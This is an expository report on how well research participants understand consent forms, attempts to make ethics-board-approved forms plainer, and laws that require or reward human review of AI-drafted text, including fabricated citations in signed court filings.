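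In the stroke-form trial, 76 percent of participants said they had read carefully or very carefully, but participants knew that the researchers would test them and had to wait for a timer on each page. Few patients read under such conditions. According to *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials*, people who read a form carefully tend to score higher on knowledge of the study. Education may explain part of this, since careful readers in some of the studies were better educated.

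### What participants understand

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of people in clinical trials, or their parents or guardians. It excluded simulations and attempts to improve consent, so its figures describe ordinary practice. Of the participants, 75.8 percent understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 74.7 percent understood that joining was voluntary. Only 53.3 percent understood what a placebo is (an inactive treatment used for comparison), and 52.1 percent understood randomization.

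Their figures on risk vary with the question asked. While 67.0 percent of participants understood potential risks and side effects, only 54.9 percent could name at least one risk. Studies with open-ended questions also found less understanding of some topics than studies that let people choose from a list. All these averages are rough because results varied widely across studies. For understanding of randomization, the confidence interval runs from 41 to 63 percent.

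Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement in any part of participants' understanding over 30 years, though consent forms generally grew longer in that time. The extra pages may have helped people understand more complicated trials, or the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect a gain. But the results give no sign that longer forms left participants better informed.

Newer reviews haven't changed this conclusion. *The reality of informed consent* found that only a small minority of participants clearly and accurately understood everything they had agreed to. Wu and colleagues published an updated meta-analysis in 2024, but PLOS ONE retracted it the next year (*Retraction*, 2025).

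Reviewers of the research have long considered conversation more promising than a better form. Flory and Emanuel concluded in 2004 that revised forms and multimedia had only limited success, and that more time talking one-on-one with a member of the study team or a neutral educator seemed most effective. Nishimura and colleagues were more optimistic about forms. In their review, 9 of 22 attempts to improve the form significantly raised understanding, compared with 3 of 6 attempts to extend the discussion. The best evidence for discussion may be a trial by Aaronson and colleagues, in which a phone call from a cancer nurse raised patients' scores from 66 to 83 percent. But six attempts are too few to establish that talking works better in general. Extra conversation also takes staff time with every participant, while a board and a researcher need to fix a form only once.

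### What a reading-grade limit could achieve

In the stroke-form trial, a form's reading grade was a poor guide to how well people understood it. Readers of the 14-page form scored 10 percentage points higher than readers of the 3-page form, though the two forms were less than one grade apart. The 3-page and 21-page forms were more than five grades apart, but their readers' scores differed by less than 4 points. A board that relied on reading grades would have slightly preferred the 3-page form to the 14-page form, which people understood best.

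Older trials also suggest that such a rule would have limited effects. In one trial that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, Davis and colleagues simplified a form from college level to grade 7, shortened it and added graphics, but comprehension scores rose only from 56 to 58 percent. In Walters and Hamrell's trial of 317 healthy volunteers, scores were 79 percent with a grade 6 form and 77 percent with the standard form.

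Readers understood some plainer forms much better. When Murphy and colleagues gave women at risk of HIV an illustrated form written at a grade 6 level, scores rose from 70 to 83 percent. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* describes a study by Young and colleagues in which people understood a grade 6 form significantly better than a grade 16 one. Plain wording probably helps most when the original is extremely difficult or its readers struggle with such texts. In ordinary studies where staff also give an explanation, a board that enforced only a grade limit should expect scores to rise by perhaps a few percentage points, and possibly not at all.

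A grade limit would also miss some of the most useful changes, because the reading-grade formula doesn't measure pictures. Tait and colleagues showed parents the risks and benefits of a study as text, tables or pictographs (rows of small symbols representing people). Pictographs raised the share of correct answers to 67 percent, from 49 percent with text. Tables produced 45 percent, which was not significantly different from text.

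The formula also doesn't measure whether the reader knows the language. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* tested consent forms for cancer treatment outside research on people with limited English. Of those given a bilingual form, 60 percent understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 35 percent of those given only the English form. The study had just 91 participants, but the result makes sense, and a board could not have achieved it by shortening English sentences.

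### The value of equal understanding

A shorter form can be an improvement without raising test scores, because it takes less time to read. The concise START form was about 4,100 words shorter than the standard one, which saves about 17 minutes at 238 words a minute. If all 4,229 participants had read every word, giving everyone the concise form instead of the standard one would have saved about 1,200 hours. The actual saving would have been smaller, because many people wouldn't have read every word. Still, 10.7 percent of those given the concise form found it too long, compared with 19.2 percent of those given the standard one.

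A board may fear that cutting a form will leave people less informed, but START tested this in more than 4,000 people making a real decision and found equal scores. Since the concise template already contained the required elements, anyone who wants to add another 4,000 words should be able to explain what participants would gain from them.

But a board can't use a comprehension test to decide which sentences are safe to cut. START's test had 16 questions and the stroke-form trial's had 14, mostly on matters that concern every participant. If a form dropped a warning that matters only to people with a rare allergy, the average score would stay almost the same, but someone with that allergy could be badly hurt. A board that approves a shorter form therefore still has to compare the risks listed in the form with those in the protocol.

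## Attempts to make consent review produce readable forms

If people understand a shorter form about as well as a long one, the practical problem is getting boards and researchers to produce shorter, plainer ones. Regulators, universities and researchers have tried changing the opening of the form, the number of boards that review it, the text researchers start from and the people who edit it. Among the changes measured across many forms, a plain template at one university improved reading grade the most. Most of the other changes have little evidence behind them, and few of the people who made them tested the results on readers.

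### A summary at the front

The revised Common Rule, which the government announced in January 2017 and calls the 2018 Requirements, requires consent to "begin with a concise and focused presentation of the key information" that would help someone see why they might or might not want to join the study. The rule doesn't shorten the rest of the form. Any required element that the summary omits or covers only in part must still appear later.

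Detailed federal advice on these summaries came only in March 2024. FDA's *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent* (2024), a draft written jointly with OHRP, recommends a summary of no more than a few pages that starts with whatever matters most in the study. The summary doesn't have to mention every required element. The draft suggests asking patient groups or prospective participants what they would consider key, and it allows illustrations and video. Its appendix contains a sample summary for an invented trial, with a format based partly on research into how layout affects how well people understand prescription drug information. Few templates have that much evidence behind them, although reading about a prescribed drug is different from deciding whether to join an experiment.

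In early 2026 the FDA and OHRP still listed the guidance as a draft, and it will not be binding even when final. The FDA's 2022 proposal to add the summary requirement to its own regulations was also unfinished. A company that pays for its own drug trial therefore doesn't have to provide a summary, though the FDA has said that providing one is compatible with its policies.

Drug companies welcomed the draft's flexibility, but RAPS reports that their trade association, PhRMA, asked the agencies for examples of when a sponsor could use illustrations or video. A sponsor that expects a board to object to anything unusual will probably stick to text until it can cite official guidance that supports an alternative.

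There is some evidence on whether consent forms have summaries, but very little on whether the summaries help. Gelinas and colleagues could not identify a summary in about a quarter of the federally funded trial forms they examined, and the forms that had one were longer. In the 2026 comprehension trial, readers understood a 3-page form based on the FDA's sample about as well as the 21-page original. But the short form replaced the long one instead of preceding it, so the trial didn't test what happens when someone reads a summary and then faces another 20 pages. The best argument for summaries is that many people stop reading early, and they will at least have seen the main points.

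### One board for many hospitals

Single-board review removes the stage at which local boards used to rewrite an approved form. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the Common Rule and NIH policy already require single-board review for most federally funded research. In September 2022, the FDA proposed a similar rule for the trials it regulates. On June 22, 2026, the federal health department (HHS) said the FDA would continue with that rule as part of Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up American clinical trials. The rule may still be some way off, since formal rulemaking can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026).

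Better consent forms are at most a secondary reason for this reform. In its proposal, FDA (2022) said it wanted to streamline review and reduce administrative burdens without compromising the protection of participants. HHS now emphasizes foreign competition, noting that China overtook the United States in its share of phase I trials in 2021 and that Australian trials begin within 70 days of the final protocol.

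Still, dropping local review should improve the forms, because local review raised their reading grade by about 0.9 and introduced errors in the before-and-after comparisons. But this would only preserve the form that the central board approved. The cancer groups' forms were already long before any local board saw them, and in SPRINT, the blood pressure trial, forms from boards that served several sites were no easier to read than the rest. When one board approves a single form for every hospital, all the participants get the same explanation, whether it is clear or not.

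The reform may also remove fewer local edits than it appears to. Ropes & Gray expects that institutions will have to settle how a single board will handle local matters, including state law, and how to divide responsibilities between that board and the hospitals relying on it. In the Parkinson's trial that Ravina and colleagues studied, three quarters of the local changes were institutions' standard language. If each hospital can still insist on its own paragraphs about injury or privacy, much of that text will remain.

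A growing share of reviews takes place outside hospitals and universities. Independent boards, which don't belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 25 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, according to GAO. The number of these boards fell over the same period, largely because of mergers partly funded by private equity. A plainly worded template at one of the large independent boards could therefore improve more forms than a template at any single university, though sponsors would need to cooperate.

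### A plain-language template in Arkansas

The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences changed the text that researchers start from when they write consent forms. In *Improving readability of informed consents for research at an academic medical institution*, Hadden, Prince and colleagues (2017) began by scoring 217 forms that the university's board had approved between 2013 and 2015. They used three readability formulas on each form, and the average was grade 10.

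The university's health literacy center then spent more than a year writing a new template with the board, a research ethicist and the university's institute for clinical research, with input from research participants. The center rescored the text whenever somebody added or changed an element, so nobody could add a difficult paragraph without the others noticing. Finally, the team showed the template to a focus group of patients with low health literacy. The finished version met the regulatory requirements at a grade 5 reading level, so the required content doesn't force boards to write templates at grade 10.

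The team put the template on the board's website, with examples of plain wording for the parts that describe a particular study, and trained the board's committees to use it. Researchers did not have to use it, and about half of the forms approved over the following year did.

| Approved forms | Number | Average grade | At grade 8 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the template | 217 | 10 | About 7% |
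| The following year, with the template | 41 | 7 | 90% |
| The following year, without it | 42 | 10 | 12% |

(The 7 percent follows from the increase that Hadden and colleagues report in the share of forms at grade 8 or below.)

The template probably caused most of the difference. If the researchers who chose it had simply been those who already wrote plainly, the other group's forms should have become harder to read than the old average, but they stayed at grade 10. The conclusion isn't certain, because the averages are rounded to whole grades and the mix of studies may have changed between periods.

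The same board approved both groups of forms. After its committees had been trained, it still approved 37 forms that did not use the template and had a reading level above grade 8, so approval evidently did not ensure plain language. The difference in readability came from the text that researchers had in front of them when they began to write.

The forms that used the template scored two grade levels above it, presumably because researchers had to describe their own procedures and risks. The cooperative cancer groups' forms also scored at a higher grade level than the National Cancer Institute's template. A board that wants finished forms at grade 8 should therefore write its template at about grade 6.

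The Arkansas results cover only studies that the university's own investigators designed. Outside boards often oversee company trials, cancer trials and other multisite studies. Local investigators may have little control over those consent forms, which also tend to be the longest. Hadden and colleagues did not report whether the forms became shorter, and they left comprehension for later research.

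### Editors and software

Even with a good template, somebody has to explain the study itself in plain words, and researchers may not be able to do this unaided. In *Applying a Digital Health Checklist and Readability Tools to Improve Informed Consent*, Nebeker, Gholami and colleagues (2021) took an approved form, with a grade 12.6 reading level, for a study in which mothers and babies would wear sensors at home. Three researchers on the team rewrote it separately, aiming for grade 6 to 8, but their versions scored 12.4, 12.0 and 12.58.

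These writers study consent and were trying hard to write plainly, and the best of them improved readability by about half a grade level. When a board asks an investigator to simplify a form's language, the investigator probably won't do much better. This may be one reason the revised forms in North Carolina were no plainer than the unrevised ones.

The team then combined the easiest passages and consulted an outside specialist in plain-language consent forms, who used software that suggests simpler wording. The final version scored 9.2 and had 679 words, down from 2,464. (The abstract gives the original length as 6,424 words, apparently with the digits in the wrong order.) One paragraph on how the staff would protect participants' privacy went from 100 words to 52.

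The specialist and the software worked together, so their effects cannot be separated. Even together, they missed the target by more than a grade. Some of the remaining difficulty came from wording the board required on indemnification and the duty to report crimes such as child abuse. The team found this text nearly impossible to simplify.

Although the short version is almost three quarters shorter than the original form, Nebeker and colleagues state that it contains all the elements that federal rules require. But when they compared it with their own checklist for studies that use digital devices, it covered only two of seven points on privacy and two of ten on data management. The privacy gaps were already in the approved original. Not every point on the checklist applies to every study, but a family that agrees to wear sensors at home would probably want to know more about where the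 recordings go. An editor asked only for plainer language has no reason to notice such a gap.

A board can also require text to pass a check by readability software, as the University of Nebraska Medical Center does for opening summaries. This takes the board almost no effort, but researchers learn from a score only that their text is too hard. The experience of Nebeker's team suggests that they also need help with what to write instead. Without it, the easiest way to pass is to split the sentences and keep the difficult words.

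A language model can supply that help by rewriting a whole form in seconds. This saves most of the work of a first draft, but someone still has to check it. A model that shortens a list of side effects may leave out a rare but important one, or may turn "could help you" into "will help you", and the reading grade would improve in both cases. To evaluate such rewriting fairly, researchers therefore have to count errors against the protocol and ask readers questions, as well as compare grades before and after. They should also record who checked the rewrite and what they compared it with. Review boards are not an obvious choice to do this checking, given the errors that Albala found in approved forms.

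### Testing on readers

A specialist editor and a readability formula both predict what readers will find hard, and the alternative is to ask readers. The European Union's medicines directive requires the leaflets in medicine packages to reflect consultations with the patients they are meant for. The company normally has people read the leaflet before a regulator approves it.

The European Commission's readability guideline describes a common method for testing leaflets. An interviewer gives the leaflet to 20 people and asks them to find particular facts and explain them in their own words. The leaflet passes if 90 percent of people can find a piece of information and 90 percent of those can show that they understand it. This means that about 16 of the 20 (81 percent) have to get each question right.

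A test of this size is good at catching serious problems but poor at catching moderate ones. If only half of all readers would understand an instruction, the leaflet has about a 0.6 percent chance of passing, which requires at least 16 of 20 readers to get it right. If 70 percent would understand it, the chance of passing rises to about 24 percent. Repeating the test after each revision helps, provided the company doesn't just keep testing until the leaflet passes by luck.

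Readers also can't tell whether a document is true. If a form said that a drug had no serious risks, twenty people could repeat that correctly and the form would pass, even if the protocol listed seizures. Experts therefore still have to check the content, but they can do this by comparing the form with the protocol, which suits them better than guessing what a stranger will understand.

Testing a consent form seems to take a modest amount of time. Twenty half-hour interviews take ten hours, plus the time to find the people and revise the text. By comparison, Dolly Katz spent hundreds of hours answering boards' comments, mostly about wording, on the forms for one tuberculosis study. A separate test would be hard to justify for a study with 30 participants. The Arkansas approach has an advantage there, because a university that tests its template once improves the standard text in every form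 that uses it.

### Recording the conversation instead

Some critics have given up on repairing the form. Leonard Glantz of Boston University's School of Public Health, who wrote the 2025 essay subtitled "Time to End the Charade", sat on review boards over a period of fifty years and spent much of that time debating the exact wording of consent forms. He now thinks this was a mistake. Glantz would have researchers record their conversation with each prospective participant and would ban using the standard written form in place of that conversation. Researchers would work from a checklist of the required elements, not a script, and adapt the explanation to the listener. Participants would receive a short pamphlet and could have a copy of the recording.

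He would keep the boards but give them a different job. They would listen to a sample of the recordings to find out whether staff were explaining studies properly and who needed more training. For the first time, boards would have regular evidence of what participants had been told.

In 2001 a national bioethics commission recommended letting researchers document consent in ways other than a form, such as tapes, witnesses or follow-up phone calls. In 2013 India's Supreme Court ordered the government to videotape trials of five new drugs, after allegations that foreign companies were exploiting weak rules.

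Glantz concedes that he has little evidence that recordings would work better. The trials of longer discussions give him some support, but they added a conversation to the form and did not test removing the form. A recording also shows only what the researcher said, unless the participant has to explain the study back. He suggests researchers could ask for this, and it would probably be the most valuable part of the change.

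His plan also depends on federal auditors agreeing to judge each conversation as a whole instead of checking individual words and phrases. Otherwise, institutions could protect themselves simply by having researchers read the old form aloud. Since federal regulations generally require a written form, the government would have to change the law before hospitals could try his proposal in full.

### What federal inspectors measure

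Boards at medical schools under federal investigation wrote plainer templates, so inspectors may influence boards more than a new rule could. But they visit very few boards. GAO found in 2023 that OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, while the FDA had averaged 133 inspections of all kinds. The FDA later calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times as many as it was carrying out.

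The FDA also found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to visit each independent board at least once every five years, and it is exploring AI tools that might let it inspect more boards. OHRP told GAO that staff cuts had slowed its own improvements.

More inspections would help readers of consent forms only if inspectors looked at something that matters to those readers. Neither agency had assessed how well boards protect people, so GAO recommended that the agencies examine ways to measure this and adopt suitable ones. It suggested peer audits of board meetings, mock protocols, and surveys of board members, investigators and participants. Experts discussed the options at public meetings in 2023 and 2024, and an advisory committee said that research on which methods work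 would need funding. Although HHS had adopted no new measure, GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented because it judged that the discussions met the recommendation's intent.

Closing the recommendation as "implemented" is defensible, because GAO had asked the agencies to adopt new measures only "as appropriate". But the government still can't say how well boards protect participants, and the official status makes that easy to overlook.

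Mock protocols seem the most informative of the options GAO listed. An inspector could send several boards the same invented study, with a protocol that includes a dangerous dose and a consent form that omits a risk, and count how many boards noticed each error. The boards would have to believe the study was real, or they would read it more carefully than usual. This would show whether boards catch serious errors, which page counts and reading grades can't.

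### Stopping dangerous studies

Defenders of ethics boards can reply that consent forms are a minor part of the boards' work. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* describes the boards' duties as making sure that a sound design minimizes the risks, that researchers select participants fairly, and that vulnerable groups are protected. A board that stops one lethal experiment may do more good than by editing a thousand forms. A survey of consent forms would not include the stopped study, because nobody would hand out its form.

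History supports this view up to a point. Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards* describes the system as a response to researchers' tendency "to behave abominably when left unmonitored". The men at Tuskegee needed someone with the power to end the study rather than a better form. Glantz argues that nobody who understood the study would have agreed to join it, and the researchers even asked local doctors not to give the men penicillin.

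Government officials regularly reviewed the Tuskegee study and approved its continuation. The boards that Congress later required differ in important ways, such as having a member from outside the institution. But the case shows that review protects people only when reviewers are willing to refuse approval.

There is little direct evidence on how often modern boards prevent harm. In the meetings that Lidz and colleagues recorded, members often failed to mention risks and benefits that the application had covered inadequately, which counts against the defence. But some researchers may never propose a dangerous study because they know a board would reject it, and this benefit would not appear in the minutes. Consent-form data can't settle the question.

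Critics and defenders are now arguing about how broad the boards' role should be. *AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards* (Academic Freedom Alliance, 2026) accuses boards of drifting from assessing risk toward supervising the content and politics of research. *Trust, friction and the ethics review* (Research Ethics Review, 2026), a reply to such criticism by a member of an Australian ethics committee, argues that boards also have duties to researchers, institutions and the wider public. Its author accepts many of the complaints about delay and paperwork but thinks critics use them to justify narrowing the boards' purpose, which needs a separate argument.

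Both sides would probably agree on one of the critics' examples, in which a board made researchers warn professors that filling in a survey on a laptop in public might compromise their privacy. The Australian author calls this absurd but points out that complying takes less time than complaining. Complying does save the researcher time, but it also fills forms with sentences that nobody needs.

The government's current plans mostly concern the boards' workload. According to HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, the department is considering a revision of the Common Rule that would clarify terms, exempt more low-risk research and make trivial protocol changes easier to approve. None of its examples concerns the readability of consent forms. The proposed text had not appeared by September 20, 2026, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research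 Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a critical newsletter article. Exempting low-risk studies could give boards more time for dangerous ones, as the boards' defenders would want. But HHS's inspector general is asking whether boards could help prevent fraud by reviewing payments to participants, which would give them another task.

Even if boards prevent a great deal of harm, that wouldn't justify the forms they approve. GAO says boards are meant to ensure that researchers minimize the risks and that participants have enough information to consent. These tasks require different skills, and the same committee doesn't have to do both. A board could still stop a study and check the listed risks against the protocol, while a specialist edited the form and a small group of readers tested whether it was clear.

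## Rules that require or reward human sign-off on AI text

Lawmakers and regulators treat human approval as a safeguard for AI-written text, much as they do for consent forms. Some of their rules require a person to approve an AI draft before anyone sends it. Others reward approval by letting the sender omit a notice that AI wrote the text. None of the main rules requires anyone to check whether readers end up better informed. Courts have the best public record of what signers miss. They require a signature on filings and can penalize the signer, yet invented cases have still reached judges.

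### Patient messages in California

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. According to JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers*, this exemption applies only if the review happens before the message is sent, and the law doesn't cover messages about scheduling or billing.

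Legislators added the exemption while the bill was under consideration, according to a Medical Board of California analysis (2024). The law doesn't say what the clinician should look for, how long the reading should take or what record to keep. If a nurse skimmed a draft for five seconds, the clinic could probably still claim the exemption, and a regulator would have trouble proving that it didn't apply. Medical boards can discipline doctors who break the law, but according to LexBlog, the law doesn't directly regulate what the messages contain. A doctor who approves a message with the wrong dose may face a malpractice claim but hasn't violated AB 3030.

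The exemption also means that after a review, the patient may get neither the notice, which is a reason to read with more care, nor the instructions on whom to contact. Without the notice, the patient can't tell an AI draft from a letter the doctor wrote. Whether the exemption is worthwhile depends on whether clinicians catch most of the errors in the drafts they approve or just skim them.

It is also unclear how much review the law encourages. A clinic that dislikes the notice can avoid it by having a clinician read every draft. But adding the notice takes almost no effort, so a short-staffed clinic might do that and skip the review.

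### Published text in the European Union

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to published text. Under Article 50(4), an organization that uses AI to generate or alter text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it did so. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

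This duty has applied since August 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide from the law firm COBALT. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27 according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The package did not postpone the disclosure duty. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the extra time covers only a separate duty to label AI output, and only for systems that were on the market before August 2.

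A newspaper whose editors read everything already meets both conditions for the exemption. Other publishers have to do a little more than a Californian clinic, because somebody must take responsibility for the text. That can be the company itself, so no individual has to be named. Article 50(4) doesn't specify how thorough the review must be or require a record of it.

### Investment advertising

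FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, requires approval of retail communications, which it defines as written communications that go to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. Under its Rule 2210, a registered principal, meaning a supervisor qualified for the task, must approve each one before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, with some exceptions. The text must be fair and balanced, without false, exaggerated or misleading claims. The firm must keep a copy with the principal's name and the date of approval.

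FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or AI wrote them, but the approval requirement depends on the audience. A principal must approve an AI-drafted newsletter for 5,000 customers. A chatbot's answer to one customer may count as correspondence, which firms can supervise more flexibly. Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* that firms must still retain records of chatbot output.

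This rule is unusually informative because FINRA's staff also reread many of the approved communications. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) gives results for required filings from 2023 to 2025, all of which a principal should have approved before filing. Staff found that 24 percent of the 4,501 communications filed before first use broke the rules, as did 10 percent of the 172,898 filed afterward, when customers could already have seen them.

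New firms account for most of the 24 percent. They must file in advance during their first year, and 889 of their 1,295 filings (69 percent) broke the rules. Without them, the rate for advance filings would be about 6 percent. The comparison is rough because new firms must file everything they distribute widely, while established firms mostly file material on particular products. But a principal's approval evidently guarantees little at a firm still learning the rules.

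These figures don't show how many mistakes principals caught, since FINRA has no comparison group of unapproved communications. They also include technical violations, and nobody has separated AI text from the rest. Still, boards that approve consent forms get no comparable feedback. If OHRP reread thousands of approved forms a year and told each board what it had missed, the boards would at least learn from their errors.

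FINRA now wants to end universal approval, partly because AI can produce so many communications so quickly. Under its July 2026 proposal, each firm would decide which retail communications need approval in advance, based on factors such as the complexity of the product and the qualifications of whoever prepared the text. Firms that let some go out unapproved would have to train their staff and monitor the results. FINRA predicts no material loss of investor protection. It took comments until September 11, and the current rule applies until the Securities and Exchange Commission approves a new one.

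Sarthak Gupta, who works on the risks of financial models, thinks the choice between the old rule and the proposal misses the point. When a model drafts ten thousand communications, "reviewing any one of them is theater", Gupta writes in *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*. Gupta would instead require firms to show that they control the system that writes the communications. The workload supports this objection, since ten thousand messages at two minutes each would take a principal 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

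Reviewing a sample can still be useful. If a principal read 100 randomly chosen messages and found no errors, the firm could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of the whole batch had an error the principal would recognize. This helps the firm judge the system, though it doesn't help a customer who receives one of the bad messages.

### Clinicians' approval in Illinois and Texas

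A few states require clinicians to approve AI output. A 2025 Illinois law on psychotherapy lets licensed professionals use AI to generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations only if they review and approve them. It forbids them to let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, even with their approval. A Texas law from the same year lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis only if they review the records it creates, in line with the state medical board's standards for records.

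The table lists these rules alongside those for court filings. None of them requires anyone to measure reader outcomes or sets a minimum review time.

| Rule | Approval is | Who approves | What they must check | When | Record of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | Rewarded (no AI notice) | Licensed or certified health care provider | Not specified | Before sending | None required |
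| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Rewarded (no AI disclosure) | Any human reviewer, if a person or company takes editorial responsibility | Not specified | Before publication | None required by the article |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | Required | Registered principal | Fair, balanced and not misleading | Before first use or filing | Principal's name and date |
| Illinois psychotherapy law | Required | Licensed professional | Not specified | Before use | Not specified |
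| Texas law on AI in diagnosis | Required | Health care practitioner | AI-created records, to the medical board's standards | Not specified | Not specified |
| Federal court filings, Rule 11 | Required | Lawyer, or a litigant without one | Existing law supports the claims, after reasonable inquiry | Before filing | Signature on the filing |
| Florida court rule (2026) | Required | Lawyer, or a litigant without one | Cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate | At filing | Verification with the filing |

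The two exemptions require the least of the approver and would also be the hardest to enforce. To show that a clinic owed its patients a notice, a regulator would have to prove that nobody had read the message. FINRA and the courts can look at the text and hold the signer responsible for what is wrong with it.

### Fabricated citations in signed filings

American lawyers had to vouch for their filings long before language models existed. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) explains that under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, a signature certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports the filing. A lawyer can usually check whether a cited case exists with one search in a legal database. Yet in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent example of a failure to check, lawyers submitted cases that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 the judge imposed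 a $5,000 penalty and found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance".

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, maintains a worldwide database of court decisions about such errors. It listed 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that documented cases also include judges' own orders.

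Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database's 1,492 American entries as of October 12. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026 by that date.

The database records a payment in only 158 of the 587 entries for these lawyers, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. The largest payment was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which the court said that deleting the fake cases while leaving their statements of law in place did not count as a correction. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months.

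Some of the mistakes could have done serious harm. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. In such a case, the client relies on the lawyer to check the text at least as much as the judge does.

Ignorance can't explain every case. In November 2026 a Delaware court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over false quotations, although he chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how he removed the quotation marks after learning that the quotations did not exist, but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

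These failures resemble those in Albala's department, where consent forms contradicted their own protocols. In both cases the approver could have found the error by opening a second document. The court cases came to light because judges and opposing lawyers have a reason to look up citations and the means to do it. A patient can't easily check an approved AI message against the medical record, so similar failures in clinics could go unnoticed for much longer.

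### Missing denominators and a recent decline

The database can't show how often signers fail, because it includes only errors that somebody caught and a court then discussed. Charlotin states that it doesn't track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. It also omits the fakes that careful lawyers removed before filing, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from it.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, gives a rough estimate of one hallucination case per 41,000 American cases. It is based on the 955 or so hallucination cases known at the time and about 40 million cases filed since January 2023. Clio warns that the true number of hallucination cases is almost certainly higher. The denominator is also far too large, since many of the 40 million cases involved no AI. It should be the number of AI-assisted filings, which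 nobody knows.

The use of AI in court filings has certainly grown. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which the AI-generated text flagged by a detector rose from about 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, but those mistakes are unlikely to explain a change this large. Part of the increase in fake citations must simply reflect greater use of AI.

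The number of new cases has recently fallen. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline of almost a fifth. The fourth-quarter count was 117 by late November and will rise as the quarter ends and older decisions turn up. If AI use kept growing, courts noticed fakes in a shrinking share of AI-assisted filings.

Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and told Robert there aren't that many cases, all things considered. An earlier experiment gives this explanation little support. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Error rates fell at first but then stopped falling consistently, and GPT-5.1 got 6.57 percent of its citations wrong. But GPT-5.1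 came out in late 2025, so the test can't show whether the models lawyers used in 2026 were better.

The errors may also have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law. A search exposes an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the argument. Some of the decline could therefore be due to courts missing more of the errors.

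### Extra certificates

Many judges have responded by requiring another signature. Yeary (2026) lists several such orders, including one from a New York judge who requires certification that a human being has verified and reviewed the filing. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The rule also covers people without lawyers. Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the court wanted a uniform approach across the state. Texas has proposed something similar.

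Others consider the extra step unnecessary. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule but declined to adopt it, Vaquill reports. An Illinois magistrate judge withdrew an order on AI as no longer needed and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* objects that some orders are vague and others cover software that doesn't invent citations.

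Nobody seems to have compared the rate of fake citations in courts with and without these orders. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the current mix of orders and sanctions has done little to stop fake citations. The growth in cases through 2025 is consistent with that, but it can't show how many more fakes there would have been without the orders. The recent decline doesn't prove that certificates work either, because it began before Florida's rule could have had much effect, and the database counts court decisions, which may come months after the filings they concern.

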